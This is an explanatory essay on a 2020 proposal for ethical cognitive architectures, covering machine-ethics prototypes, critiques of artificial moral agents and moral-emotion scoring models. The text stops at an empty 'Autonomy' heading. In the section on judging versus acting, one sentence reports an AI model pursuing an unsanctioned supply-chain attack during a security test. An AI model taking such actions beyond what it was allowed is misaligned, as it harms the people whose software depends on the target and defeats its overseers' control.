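# The proposal for ethical cognitive architectures by Salvador Cervantes, Sonia López and José-Antonio Cervantes

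## The paper, its terms and the survey behind it

An ethical cognitive architecture is a general software model of the mind that can make ethical judgments as well as perceive, remember and plan. The idea belongs to machine ethics, a field in which computer scientists and moral philosophers study how a program or robot could take right and wrong into account. Much of the field's practical work has been on single-purpose systems, such as a program that advises on one kind of medical decision. Cervantes, López and Cervantes (2020), three computer scientists at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico, argue instead for building ethics into general models of the mind. Their paper, *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents*, gives reasons for doing so and lists the problems that researchers would have to solve first.

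Salvador Cervantes is the first author and José-Antonio Cervantes the corresponding author. They and Sonia López all worked in the university's computer science department in Ameca. The journal *Cognitive Systems Research* put the nine-page paper online in September 2020. The paper contains no experiment or new software. Its authors give two reasons for the project, one about modelling human thought and one about practical use, then discuss the mental functions an ethical cognitive architecture would need and the social conditions for using it. They say they are not joining the dispute over whether anyone should build ethical machines, which is slightly awkward because their reasons for the project are reasons to build them.

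A cognitive architecture is a general software model of how a mind perceives, remembers, decides and learns. The word "general" matters here. A chess program plays chess, but the same architecture should be able to solve a puzzle, hold a conversation or steer a robot, depending on the knowledge it has to work with. Cervantes and colleagues cite a 2018 review that counted several hundred architectures from the previous 40 years, and they name four as examples:

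- Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, applies if-then rules to the contents of a working memory and sets up a subgoal when the rules give no clear next step.
- LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, runs through rapid cycles of perceiving, selecting what deserves attention and acting, and its developers have also sketched how it might make moral decisions.
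- ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly a theory of human thinking, and researchers check its predictions against people's reaction times, errors and brain scans.
- iCub is a child-sized humanoid robot, with software to match, for studying how abilities such as reaching and grasping develop.

According to Cervantes, López and Cervantes, all four are meant to be foundations for artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. The paper does not compare them or discuss which would be the best place to add ethics.

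The authors also distinguish between designing an artificial agent to act as people do and designing it to act rationally. An agent of the first kind may make mistakes, provided a person would make the same ones in that situation. An agent of the second kind, such as a chess robot, should behave correctly and consistently every time. The two aims can conflict in ethics, because a faithful copy of human judgment will include human lapses. The authors nevertheless describe the field as looking for mechanisms that make an agent's actions always ethically right.

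### Four kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical" could mean many things when applied to a machine, so the authors narrow it down using a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006.

The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anybody intended it. A robot that takes over work dangerous to human health is one example. An implicit ethical agent cannot tell right from wrong either, but its designers have built it to avoid doing wrong. The paper's example is a cash machine. Banking matters ethically because it involves other people's money, and a cash machine behaves well if it pays out or transfers the correct sum each time. Careful engineering is enough to achieve this, without the machine having any representation of honesty or theft.

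An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and uses it to make judgments. Full ethical agents make judgments too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The authors follow Moor in counting only human beings as full ethical agents, and their proposal is for explicit agents. By their definition, an ethical cognitive architecture differs from other cognitive architectures because the agents people create with it can make ethical judgments.

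In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later article for a general audience, Moor points out that an agent can be of more than one kind. For example, a care robot with a hard-wired limit on how tightly it can grip a patient's arm would be an implicit ethical agent. It would also be an explicit one if it had a program that used ethical information to decide when to call a nurse. Moor's 2006 article described explicit ethical agents as a current research challenge, and an extremely difficult one without a better understanding of ethics, machine learning and cognition. The Guadalajara authors were still describing them as a challenge in 2020.

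### The survey

They had a recent survey of artificial moral agents to work from, which José-Antonio Cervantes and five coauthors, including López, published in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* in November 2019. The survey covers models from the previous two decades and defines an artificial moral agent as a program or robot that can behave morally, or at least avoid behaving immorally.

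Read literally, the second half of that definition covers a cash machine that never short-changes anyone, because the machine avoids immoral behaviour. The 2020 paper uses "artificial moral agent" more strictly, as the common name for Moor's explicit kind. The difference affects any count of such agents, since the looser reading would include any well-made safety system.

The survey sorts the models by Moor's kinds and by how the ethics gets into the machine. Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach had proposed the usual ways of doing this in 2005. In top-down design, the builders give the agent ethical rules or principles, often from a philosophical theory such as utilitarianism (judge actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare) or deontology (judge them by duties). In bottom-up design, the agent learns ethical behaviour from experience or examples. A hybrid design does both.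 People can read and check written rules, but the rules may conflict or fail to cover a new case. An agent that learns copes better with new cases, but it may be impossible to say exactly what it has learned.

The survey classifies eleven models, five as top-down, two as bottom-up and four as hybrid. That is a small number for twenty years of work, and their tests were modest, as two of them show.

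### A robot that predicts harm

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England that was given a "consequence engine". This simulation of the robot and its surroundings runs alongside the ordinary control program and tries out possible moves before the robot makes one. It also predicts where nearby robots or people will end up.

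In their worked example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Each option gets one danger score for the robot and another for the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot turns left or stands still, it scores 0, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which keeps the person out of the hole and scores 4 for each. A robot with only a safety rule would turn left or stop. In the Bristol design, an ethical rule overrides the safety rule. When the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person, which in this example is turning right.

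The experiments used a virtual hole 60 centimetres square and a second small robot that stood in for the person. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. When the first robot was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot drove straight at the hole, the first left its course and got in the way. This triggered the second robot's collision avoidance and diverted it to safety in every run.

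For a third trial the team added another robot as a stand-in for a person, so that two stand-ins headed for the hole at once from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts as one rescue in 16 runs, two in 3 and none in 14. In those 14 runs the robot had time to save one stand-in, but after it started towards one, the engine registered the danger to the other, and the robot turned round and reached neither. The successes depended a good deal on chance, because no two runs began in exactly the same way and the robot got there in time when the engine happened to detect one danger first.

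The team deliberately left out any rule for choosing between two people, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one. A crude tie-break, such as finishing whichever rescue the robot started first, would probably have removed many of the failures, so the 58% is a poor measure of how hard the moral problem is. The robot also had a lot of help. A laptop ran the simulation, a tracking system in the room supplied everyone's position, and the programmers had fixed the model of the arena in advance, so the robot could not have responded to a change in the arena. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that an ethicist might not accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense.

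Still, it was a physical robot, which was rare. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had equipped robots with even limited moral principles, and they described most other work as theory or simulation.

### An adviser on refused treatment

MedEthEx is a program that gives advice but does not act on it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, designed it for one medical dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

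The choice involves three duties, which are to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The program takes as input a score from −2 to +2 for how far each of the two actions satisfies or violates each duty. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if the health worker doubts that it is, perhaps because the patient is in pain or under pressure from relatives. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. The potential harm can be absent, moderate or severe, and so can the loss of benefit. With two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit, there are 18 possible cases.

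The designers had the program learn from examples which duty should take priority. They gave it four cases with the answers ethicists would give, plus the same four with the two actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. In one case, a patient with a dangerous infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The patient will probably die, but the decision is fully autonomous, so the right answer is to accept it. The program used inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that searches for logical rules that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. From the four cases, it produced a general principle for when one action is preferable to the other. The principle also covered the remaining 14 cases.

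That learning is efficient, but it covers a tiny space. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, the program can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree about the cases.

The survey mistakenly attributes to MedEthEx a much larger trial, with 173 medical students and no significant difference in their grades. Fleetwood, Vaught and colleagues ran that trial on a web-based teaching aid with a similar name, and reported it in *MedEthEx Online* (2000), six years before the paper on the adviser. Students typed questions to a patient on the screen, chose a course of action themselves and got feedback on it. Of the 173 students, 89 took a bioethics course with eight lectures and eight group discussions, while the other 84 had two of the discussions replaced with computer sessions. Both groups averaged 83 in the final exam (p = 0.80).

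The groups did differ on some narrower measures. When the students later met an actor playing a patient with HIV, those who had used the program covered 69% of the points on an ethics checklist, compared with 55% for the other students. They scored lower on patient satisfaction, at 79% compared with 87%. Fleetwood and colleagues concluded that the program was a workable substitute for some discussion groups. The students made the ethical judgments in that trial, so it didn't test whether a machine can make sound ones. The evidence for the adviser is its performance on the 18 cases.

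### From the survey to the proposal

The survey's overall finding is that researchers had tested every prototype only in simple, controlled cases. Its authors conclude that the technology has a long way to go before such agents could replace human judgment in difficult or ambiguous moral situations. If anything, correcting the error about the student trial supports that finding, because it removes what seemed to be the only sizeable trial with human users among these two examples. *Computational Machine Ethics*, an overview from March 2025, names the survey as one of four earlier surveys that inspired it.

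The 2020 paper keeps that inventory unchanged and discusses what a general system would need. José-Antonio Cervantes and López had already worked with others on parts of such a system: a model of ethical decision-making, published in 2016, and a 2017 model of planning and decision-making that takes emotional information into account.

Building more prototypes like those in the survey would not obviously produce a general system. The Bristol robot's rule compares degrees of physical danger and cannot take account of a patient's religious objection to an antibiotic. MedEthEx can weigh that objection, but only after a person has turned it into numbers, and only when the choice is between accepting a refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind. The kind of architecture that Cervantes and colleagues propose would have to recognise both situations as ethical and handle them with the same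 perception, memory and reasoning it uses for everything else.

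## The two reasons for building ethics into a cognitive architecture

Cervantes and colleagues state their two reasons briefly, and both are easier to test when written out as premises. The first is about modelling the human mind:

1. Cognitive architectures aim at human-like intelligence, and some of them aim at a complete, general model of human cognition.
2. Making ethical decisions is an essential part of human intelligence.
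3. So an architecture with no model of ethical decision-making falls short of its own aim.

The second is about usefulness:

1. Agents made with current architectures cannot process ethical information.
2. Some worthwhile tasks need agents that can.
3. So an ethical cognitive architecture would let people use agents where present ones are of little help.

The authors call the second reason a hypothesis. Their main examples are simulations in which many software agents interact in a model society. Researchers could use them to study the causes of corruption and test remedies, or to study how people behave in a pandemic, when they are under stress and the government has imposed strict rules. The authors also mention care robots, but most of the questions they list about them, such as whether robots will displace human carers or leave them with fewer skills, are for employers and regulators,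 and giving robots the ability to make ethical judgments would not settle them.

The first argument is valid but limited. It would apply equally well to any other human ability, such as telling jokes, so it doesn't show that ethics is urgent to add. It also gives no reason to anyone who wants a well-behaved machine but doesn't care whether it resembles a person.

### Acting like people and acting well

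An agent could meet both of the paper's standards, making the errors people make and always acting rightly, only if people never did wrong.

Suppose 30% of people in an experiment keep money they were overpaid. An accurate model of those people would keep the money in about 30% of runs, ideally for the same reasons, and would be less accurate if it always gave the money back. A care robot that handles a patient's shopping money has to return any overpayment. Researchers would judge the model by how closely it matches what people do and the robot by whether it does what it ought to, so a change that improves one could make the other worse.

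People's moral failings go beyond a few lapses. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, cite research suggesting that emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of a situation all shape human moral judgment. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply by eight writers on machine ethics, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas says he thinks natural selection made people both selfish and moral, and he wants artificial agents to be only moral. Such an agent might behave admirably, but it would be a poor model of a human being, since on Rosas's account people act badly mainly because they favour themselves and their own group.

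The second reason has the same problem. A simulation of corruption needs some agents who will take bribes, and a simulation of a pandemic needs some who break the rules. A care robot must do neither. One architecture could perhaps serve both purposes with different settings, but that would be risky. In the same joint reply, Alan Winfield reports that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. An architecture designed to simulate wrongdoing would already include unethical behaviour that a change of settings could turn on. The 2020 paper does not specify which aim should take priority when they conflict.

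### Ethical judgment without a model of the mind

It is also unclear that a machine needs a model of human cognition to make ethical judgments. Two recent designs do without one.

In the Saarland University master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a small simulated world. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock people off the bridge by colliding with them.

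The agent's ethics module starts with no rules and learns ones that link a fact to a duty. For example, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason to avoid pushing them. When the agent neglects a duty, a "moral judge" names the duty and the fact behind it, and the agent adds a rule and ranks it above the ones it was following. One neural network then carries out rescues, while another blocks moves that would probably knock somebody into the water. In the experiments, the judge was a program with fixed rules, and its feedback taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them.

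The agent delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the only ones in which its two duties conflicted. Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no rules and learned only from rewards for deliveries and rescues and penalties for pushing. That agent carried out a rescue in all 874 runs in which one was needed, and pushed nobody. It had learned that a drowning person could survive one more step, so it let the person on the bridge move on first. It had also learned where someone was going to fall in, and went there to wait.

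So the agent without explicit reasons did better, but it did so by learning the details of one tiny world. Dargasz argues that reasons carry over to situations with different details, and that people can inspect and correct them. The reasons do carry over, but the agent applies them rigidly. In another version of the world, a collision had a 50% chance of knocking the other person into the water, and a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step. Dargasz started the reason-based agent 1,000 times from a point where its duties conflicted. It pushed the other person in 456 times and made 761 successful rescues. When the chance of drowning at each step rose to 30%, the agent still rushed to the rescue, pushing the person in 450 times and making only 413 successful rescues. Dargasz defends the fixed priority by arguing that the judge did not know the odds. A human rescuer who could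 see the odds changing would probably reconsider.

This agent borrows only the practice of acting on reasons from human thinking, and has no model of human memory, attention or emotion. However, the simulation labels the morally relevant facts for it. A general architecture might be useful for noticing that something matters morally in an unfamiliar scene, but the experiments don't test that.

The other design gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, used five commercial language models from 2024 and 2025, with their built-in reasoning switched off. The advisor's six software agents share a procedure of up to 20 steps. The advisor forms a quick judgment about a dilemma and checks it against ethical principles. If the judgment agrees with the principles, it skips most of the remaining steps. If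 they conflict, it looks for alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each one. If one judgment leads by at least 30 points, the advisor adopts it; otherwise it makes further adjustments. Finally, it reviews the result and its likely consequences.

Kim and Ahn took the procedure from Jean Piaget's account of how thinking develops through conflict and adjustment, and from reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of revising principles and judgments until they fit together. They say they call the system "cognitively grounded" because of where the procedure came from, and they don't claim that the system works like a human mind.

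They compared four versions: one model doing every step, one model divided into specialised agents, several models deliberating together, and the same group with a library of principles and past cases. Each version ran 500 times, on 20 dilemmas with five lead models and five repetitions. The version with the library beat the simplest by 0.12 points on consistency and 0.21 on how well it justified its advice, both on five-point scales. It scored 0.47 lower on how soundly it carried out the steps, and the overall averages did not differ significantly. That lower score is hard to interpret because the raters saw all the steps together for the simplest version and one at a time for the others.

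These gains are small, and the raters were the same five language models. In an earlier test of the procedure, which Kim and Ahn summarise, models gave the steps an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, while human experts gave them 3.85. The new scores may therefore be too high, and they cannot show that the advice was morally right. The study does show that a system can produce structured ethical advice without simulating a mind. Such a system can still have human failings, since Kim and Ahn also cite evidence that language models can amplify people's cognitive biases when making moral judgments.

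Making a judgment is also different from acting on it. Dargasz's agent has a direct link from its duties to its movements, but an architecture that only added the ability to judge could still produce agents that ignore their own judgments. Agents' behavior is already a practical worry. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examined why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one aimed at software that other software depends on) during a security test.

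### Trolley problems as a bad argument

The 2020 paper criticises the common practice of arguing for artificial moral agents by appealing to sacrificial dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the tunnel problem, a self-driving car must either hit a child who has fallen in its path or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

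Following earlier critics, the authors say such cases lack three kinds of realism. People may not take the story seriously (experimental realism), it does not resemble their everyday lives (mundane realism), and it may not prompt the thinking that a real moral choice would (psychological realism). The cases are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would need to do most of the time. The authors cite their own 2019 survey as one place where these problems come up, so the criticism applies partly to their earlier work.

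The argument has other problems besides realism. Rosas thinks the law should settle what a car does in a trolley-type emergency. In that case, the car needs built-in constraints and no moral reasoning of its own. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, point out that most ethical conflicts are not about life and death. Their eldercare robot has to weigh reminding a patient to take medication against respecting the patient's wishes, and both against keeping its own battery charged.

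An apparent dilemma may also have a way out. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), from a robotics laboratory at Tufts University, argues that an agent should search for other plans before accepting that every option is bad. Someone at the trolley switch with ten seconds to spare might find a way to save everybody. Dargasz's bridge is a good example, although the thesis does not present it that way. The reason-based agent treated the situation as a choice between two duties and pushed people into the water, when waiting one step would have satisfied both.

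Sacrificial dilemmas still have some value as tests. Erica Neely, another contributor to the joint reply, notes that any driver could face an unavoidable collision and that self-driving cars require people to think about it in advance. Designers should plan for such collisions, but a case this rare is a weak basis for a whole field.

### The wider case against artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine seven reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, reject all of them, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Poulsen and colleagues each wrote a separate reply, and several agree with parts of the critique.

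- Some machine ethicists say moral machines are inevitable because robots will work in places such as hospitals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work there without having a moral role. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to a human operator. Fabio Fossa replies that Corti is only a support tool, and that fully automating a task that requires moral agency in people hands over the moral role too.
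- On preventing harm, the objection is that lawnmowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, so robots need safe design and not ethics. Fossa's reply is a robot that safely goes on feeding a patient who has decided to stop eating. Nobody gets physically hurt, but the robot may still be doing wrong.
- Complex robots will meet situations that their engineers did not foresee. The critics would restrict where such machines operate, as with a Go program whose surprising moves can't hurt anyone. Neely doubts that people could confine a truly general machine in this way.
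- Moral abilities might make the public trust robots more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are meant to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process, and think it inconsistent to expect both trust and unpredictability. Rosas sees no inconsistency, because the dangerous kind of unpredictability comes from capable robots that lack moral rules. Winfield shares the critics' doubts and thinks it matters more that a robot can explain what it just did.
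- A moral robot could refuse to let people misuse it. The objection is that this limits human freedom when the right answer may be unclear, as when a breathalyser in a car stops a woman who has been drinking from escaping a violent partner. Adam Poulsen agrees that a breathalyser should not be a moral agent, and Neely calls the whole reason a bad one.
- Machines might be better moral reasoners than people. That assumes a known standard of moral truth, the critics say, and people who hand over their decisions may lose the skill of making them. Rosas replies that human rights and democratic law already supply enough agreement to start from. The Andersons would keep machines from acting alone wherever there is no consensus on what is right.
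- Building moral machines might help people understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. Winfield answers that building even simple models gives insights that are hard to get from human subjects, one being that robots are no better than people at resolving dilemmas.

The last objection bears most directly on the 2020 paper's first reason. An architecture that ran on utilitarian or duty-based rules would not be a model of human moral thinking, and Cervantes, López and Cervantes acknowledge that most existing approaches draw on such theories. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins also say that a machine built to emulate human morality would have to combine emotion, situation and evolutionary history with theory. That is guidance on what to include in a cognitive model, and hardly a reason to give up. Herzog (2021),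 in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, likewise finds the critics' answers to the last two reasons unsatisfactory, because doubts about moral truth do not rule out learning more about human morality.

The exchange over complexity suggests a better version of the first reason. Rosas argues that a machine that could learn every kind of fact would learn what harm is, and that without moral rules it would avoid harm to itself and ignore harm to others. This is a reason to put ethics into any general agent, whether or not it thinks like a person. The argument depends on the agent being general, and cognitive architectures are meant to produce general agents.

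The second reason covers two different cases. Objections about harm, trust and misuse apply fully to a care robot, but hardly at all to a simulation of corruption that runs on a university computer. Herzog makes a similar distinction, arguing that scientific study of artificial moral agents poses no significant direct threat but that companies may sell unfinished versions. An executive could buy a "moral replica" that makes decisions according to the executive's own values and never challenges them. A "moral calculator" that helps people think through ethical problems could narrow their thinking to the issues it covers, which is a fair worry about Kim and Ahn's advisor too.

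Sison and Redín (2021) raise a more basic difficulty in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. They argue that a machine following an algorithm can choose the means to a goal but not the goal itself, and that moral agency has to cover every area of life. A general architecture might come closer to covering every area than a single-purpose program could, but it might still be unable to choose its own goals. This matters less for the proposal than it might seem, because agents that make ethical judgments could be useful in a simulation even if they are not moral agents in the Aristotelian sense.

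The paper cites van Wynsberghe and Robbins among the critics of the usual reasons but does not answer their objections one by one. It still concludes that ethical mechanisms are necessary because artificial agents already interact with people.

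## Moral emotions, moral agency and autonomy

Cervantes and colleagues assume that an ethical cognitive architecture would include a coherent set of ethical rules. They say it would also need three other functions, moral emotions, moral agency and autonomy, and they use each of these terms in a sense slightly different from the usual one.

### Moral emotions

Cervantes, López and Cervantes argue that rules will leave some conflicts unresolved, because an agent in a changing world will meet situations nobody planned for, and the people and machines around it may not share its values. They propose using moral emotions such as guilt and pride to deal with these conflicts. These emotions come from breaking or keeping a moral rule, and they can arise before or after the act. An agent considering breaking a promise could work out how much guilt this would produce and weigh it against doing so.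 It could also use guilt after the act to help decide whether to do the same again.

In the paper, guilt is something the agent computes, whereas the word ordinarily refers to a feeling, usually accompanied by some urge to apologise or repair the damage. Computing guilt fits the authors' aim of building explicit ethical agents, which need not be conscious. However, their evidence that moral emotions matter comes from people, including a six-year study of moral emotions and decision-making from adolescence to early adulthood. Such a study can show that guilt helps to predict what people do, but not that a computed substitute would improve a machine's decisions.

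José-Antonio Cervantes and Sonia López had already published an ethical decision-making model with three coauthors in *Cognitive Computation* in 2016. The model scores each action open to an agent. It first evaluates who and what the action would affect, then estimates the reward and punishment the agent can expect. Next, it evaluates the action by ethical rules, each of which has a strength and an emotional charge. It combines the results into a single value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

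The authors' 2019 survey includes a case that suits this procedure. A health monitor detects a problem, but the patient feels well and doesn't want it to raise the alarm. One rule requires the monitor to protect the patient's health and another requires it to respect the patient's wishes. The numbers in this table and the simple method of adding them up are invented, only to illustrate how such a calculation works. The calculation omits the first evaluation because both options affect the same people. Keeping a rule has an emotional charge of +5 (pride) and breaking it has a charge of −5 (guilt), and each charge is multiplied by the strength of the rule.

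| | Raise the alarm | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | +2 | +3 |
| Likely punishment | −2 | −1 |
| Protect the patient's health (strength 0.9) | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Respect the patient's wishes (strength 0.6) | −3 | +3 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.5 |

If the monitor considered only reward and punishment, it would stay silent, because that would please the patient. With the ethical rules included, it raises the alarm. If the reading were only slightly abnormal, the charge on the health rule might fall from 5 to 2. Silence would then score 3.2 and the alarm −1.2, which seems like the right outcome.

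So anticipated guilt can settle a conflict that the two rules leave open, by giving each violation a size. But the decision depends on those sizes being right. If the strength of the rule about the patient's wishes were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the monitor would stay silent about the serious reading too, by 1.25 to 0.75. Somebody has to choose that number without help from the calculation. The monitor also compares only the actions on its list, whereas a nurse might ask the patient to sit down for five minutes and then take the reading again.

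MedEthEx, the program that advises on refused treatment, also gave numbers to conflicting duties, but its designers didn't need to mention emotions such as guilt. One possible reason to include emotions is that they change with the agent's state. *Cognitive Process of Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents* (Cervantes, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013), which presents an earlier version of the model, proposed that an agent's mood and emotional state should determine how much each criterion counts. Suppose the health monitor is in an anxious state and counts punishment three times as heavily. With the numbers in the table, raising the alarm now scores −2.5 and staying silent scores −1.5, so the monitor doesn't report a serious reading because of the extra weight it gives to annoying the patient.

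People do behave like this, but it would be a serious fault in a real health monitor. The same group tested the early model in simulations and found that it made virtual agents more believable when facing moral dilemmas (*A biologically inspired computational model of Moral Decision Making for autonomous agents*, 2013).

### Motives against emotions

Believability is a loose test of whether a model resembles the human mind, and comparing the model's judgments with those of real people is a stricter one. *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) makes this comparison for two models built in the cognitive architecture Clarion. Clarion has both explicit processes and implicit ones, which work without deliberate thought. It also gives an agent basic motives that influence its actions.

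The first model follows a well-known theory in which emotion and reason compete. Emotion quickly produces an aversion to harming somebody, while slower reasoning works out which action has the best consequences. In the second model, implicit and explicit processes work together in every judgment instead of competing, and the person's motives influence both. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes how the models were compared. Each model produced ratings of how permissible it was to harm one person in different versions of the trolley problem, such as pushing someone onto the tracks or dropping them there by pressing a button. Bretz and Sun compared these ratings and the models' decision speeds with human data.

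The emotion–reason model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on impersonal dilemmas, in which the harm is less direct. The motive-based model captured all the main features of the data. This result calls for some caution because the motive-based theory came from Clarion, while the emotion–reason theory had to be translated into Clarion's terms. The data also came from sacrificial dilemmas, which Cervantes, López and Cervantes consider a poor guide to everyday morality. Bretz and Sun recommended looking next at motives that matter in ordinary moral situations and at the influence of culture.

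Even so, the result raises doubts about how the 2020 paper divides up the mind. The paper covers moral emotions first and motivation only later, as a part of autonomy. If Bretz and Sun are right, motives already affect how a person judges an action, and a model that adds guilt to a set of rules but leaves out motives will get human judgment wrong.

The contrast between emotion and reason has wider problems, which even its chief proponents recognise, as Cushman (2013) points out in *Action, Outcome, and Value*. Cushman draws instead on a distinction between two ways of learning what to do. In one, an action itself acquires a good or bad value from past experience. In the other, the agent uses a model of cause and effect to predict the action's outcome. The Bristol robot, which simulated the consequences of its actions before it moved, is a clear example of the second. Anticipated guilt could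 work either way. An agent might have learned that lying is bad in itself, or it might predict that a particular lie will hurt someone.

### Learning to leave an apple alone

*A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (Plebe, 2014) applies the first kind of learning in a small neural network, made of sheets of artificial neurons that stand for areas of the brain. One sheet learns from sight and taste how rewarding an object is. Another, standing for the amygdala, learns to associate a scene with a bad reaction. A third, standing for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, compares the two and determines whether the network takes the object.

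In the first stage of training, the network saw apples and plus-shaped objects that weren't food. By the end of that stage, it decided to take the apples about 90% of the time and the other objects less than 5%. In the second stage, apples in the bottom right quarter of the scene belonged to somebody else. Whenever one appeared there, a sad and angry face followed. The network learned to leave those apples alone, taking them less than 1% of the time, while still taking more than 90% of the others.

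The network kept its preference for apples but learned not to steal them through other people's reactions, as a small child might, without anyone having written a rule against it. Plebe describes this as learning a moral rule, in the form of a strong inhibition against certain actions.

That description overstates what the network learned. It does not represent ownership and has only learned to associate apples in one corner with an unpleasant signal. Presumably any other unpleasant signal connected to the same sheet would have had the same effect, so the result does not distinguish guilt from fear of an angry face. A better test would be to move the owner's apples to a new place, or to have the owner look away. Plebe acknowledges that the model covers a single moral situation, omits several brain areas that are probably involved, and will contribute little to moral science.

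The network also learned from a perfectly reliable teacher. If the face had shown anger at the wrong things, the network would have learned the wrong rule just as well.

### Moral agency

Philosophers usually use "moral agent" to mean someone who can be answerable for what they do. It makes sense to blame an adult for breaking a promise, but not to blame a baby. For Cervantes and colleagues, agency is instead what lets an agent communicate and negotiate with people or machines to carry out a shared task. Without it, an agent would be too limited for an environment with many other agents.

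Computer scientists often use "agency" in a third sense. Bello and Bridewell (2017) argue in *There Is No Agency Without Attention* that artificial intelligence researchers have come to treat agency as acting to maximise reward, and have lost touch with the scholars and lawyers who connect it with personal accountability. Bello and Bridewell want to work towards agents that people could hold responsible. The Guadalajara definition avoids the narrow focus on reward, but it also leaves out accountability. If two devices negotiated and agreed on a terrible plan, we could not use the definition to decide which of them, if either, was to blame.

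The authors base their version of moral agency on empathy, which they describe as entering into other people's concerns and feelings so as to think in terms of their interests. An empathy system needs three parts:

- Social cognition is the ability to think about what is in someone else's mind and to connect that person's experience with one's own.
- "Mental state" is their name for the ability to put oneself in another's place, by simulating states of mind and reflecting on beliefs, knowledge and intentions.
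- Reasoning is conscious deliberation that brings competing desires and values into some consistency, so that the agent can cooperate while keeping to its own principles as far as possible.

The first two are hard to tell apart, and a programmer might well build them as one component. The third requires conscious deliberation, which is odd for an agent that need not be conscious. Cervantes, López and Cervantes probably mean deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, but they don't say so.

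Someone can also understand people without caring about them, as a good con artist knows what the victim believes and fears. A machine could use all three abilities to deceive people unless its own principles included some concern for their interests, so empathy in this sense cannot be the source of its ethics.

A second case from the 2019 survey involves devices that must choose between a service they have promised and a medical emergency. Suppose a robot in a care home has promised to take one resident to a family video call. On the way, a monitor in another room alerts it to bring a medical kit. With social cognition, the robot could recognise that the resident is expecting it and, by taking the resident's point of view, predict that almost anyone would agree to wait if they knew why. Reasoning would let it treat a short delay as compatible with a principle of keeping promises, provided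 it told the resident what was happening.

A much simpler machine could do the same without any empathy, by following a rule that emergencies come first and sending an automatic message to whoever is waiting. The case is harder when the two claims are almost equally strong, for example if the promised service is pain relief and the "emergency" is a reading from a monitor that has been wrong twice this week. The robot would then need to understand what waiting would be like for the person in pain, and also judge how far to trust the monitor.

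Cervantes, López and Cervantes recognise that cooperation may be extremely difficult, or even impossible, for devices that follow different ethical theories. A robot that always keeps its promises has little basis for agreement with one that looks only at consequences. Devices that share a theory may also disagree. Two could both aim for the best overall result, but one might measure it by the risk of death and the other by the total time that residents spend in pain. More empathy wouldn't settle this, since each device might already understand the other's position. They would need a common measure, or a person with the authority to decide.

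The book chapter *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* separates two tasks that are easily confused in this case, guaranteeing that a robot behaves permissibly and giving it the abilities it needs to take part in moral interaction. Only a robot with those abilities would have full moral autonomy. The emergency rule belongs to the first task and the Guadalajara group's empathy system to the second, though a care home could reasonably be content with a robot that only behaves permissibly.

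### Autonomy

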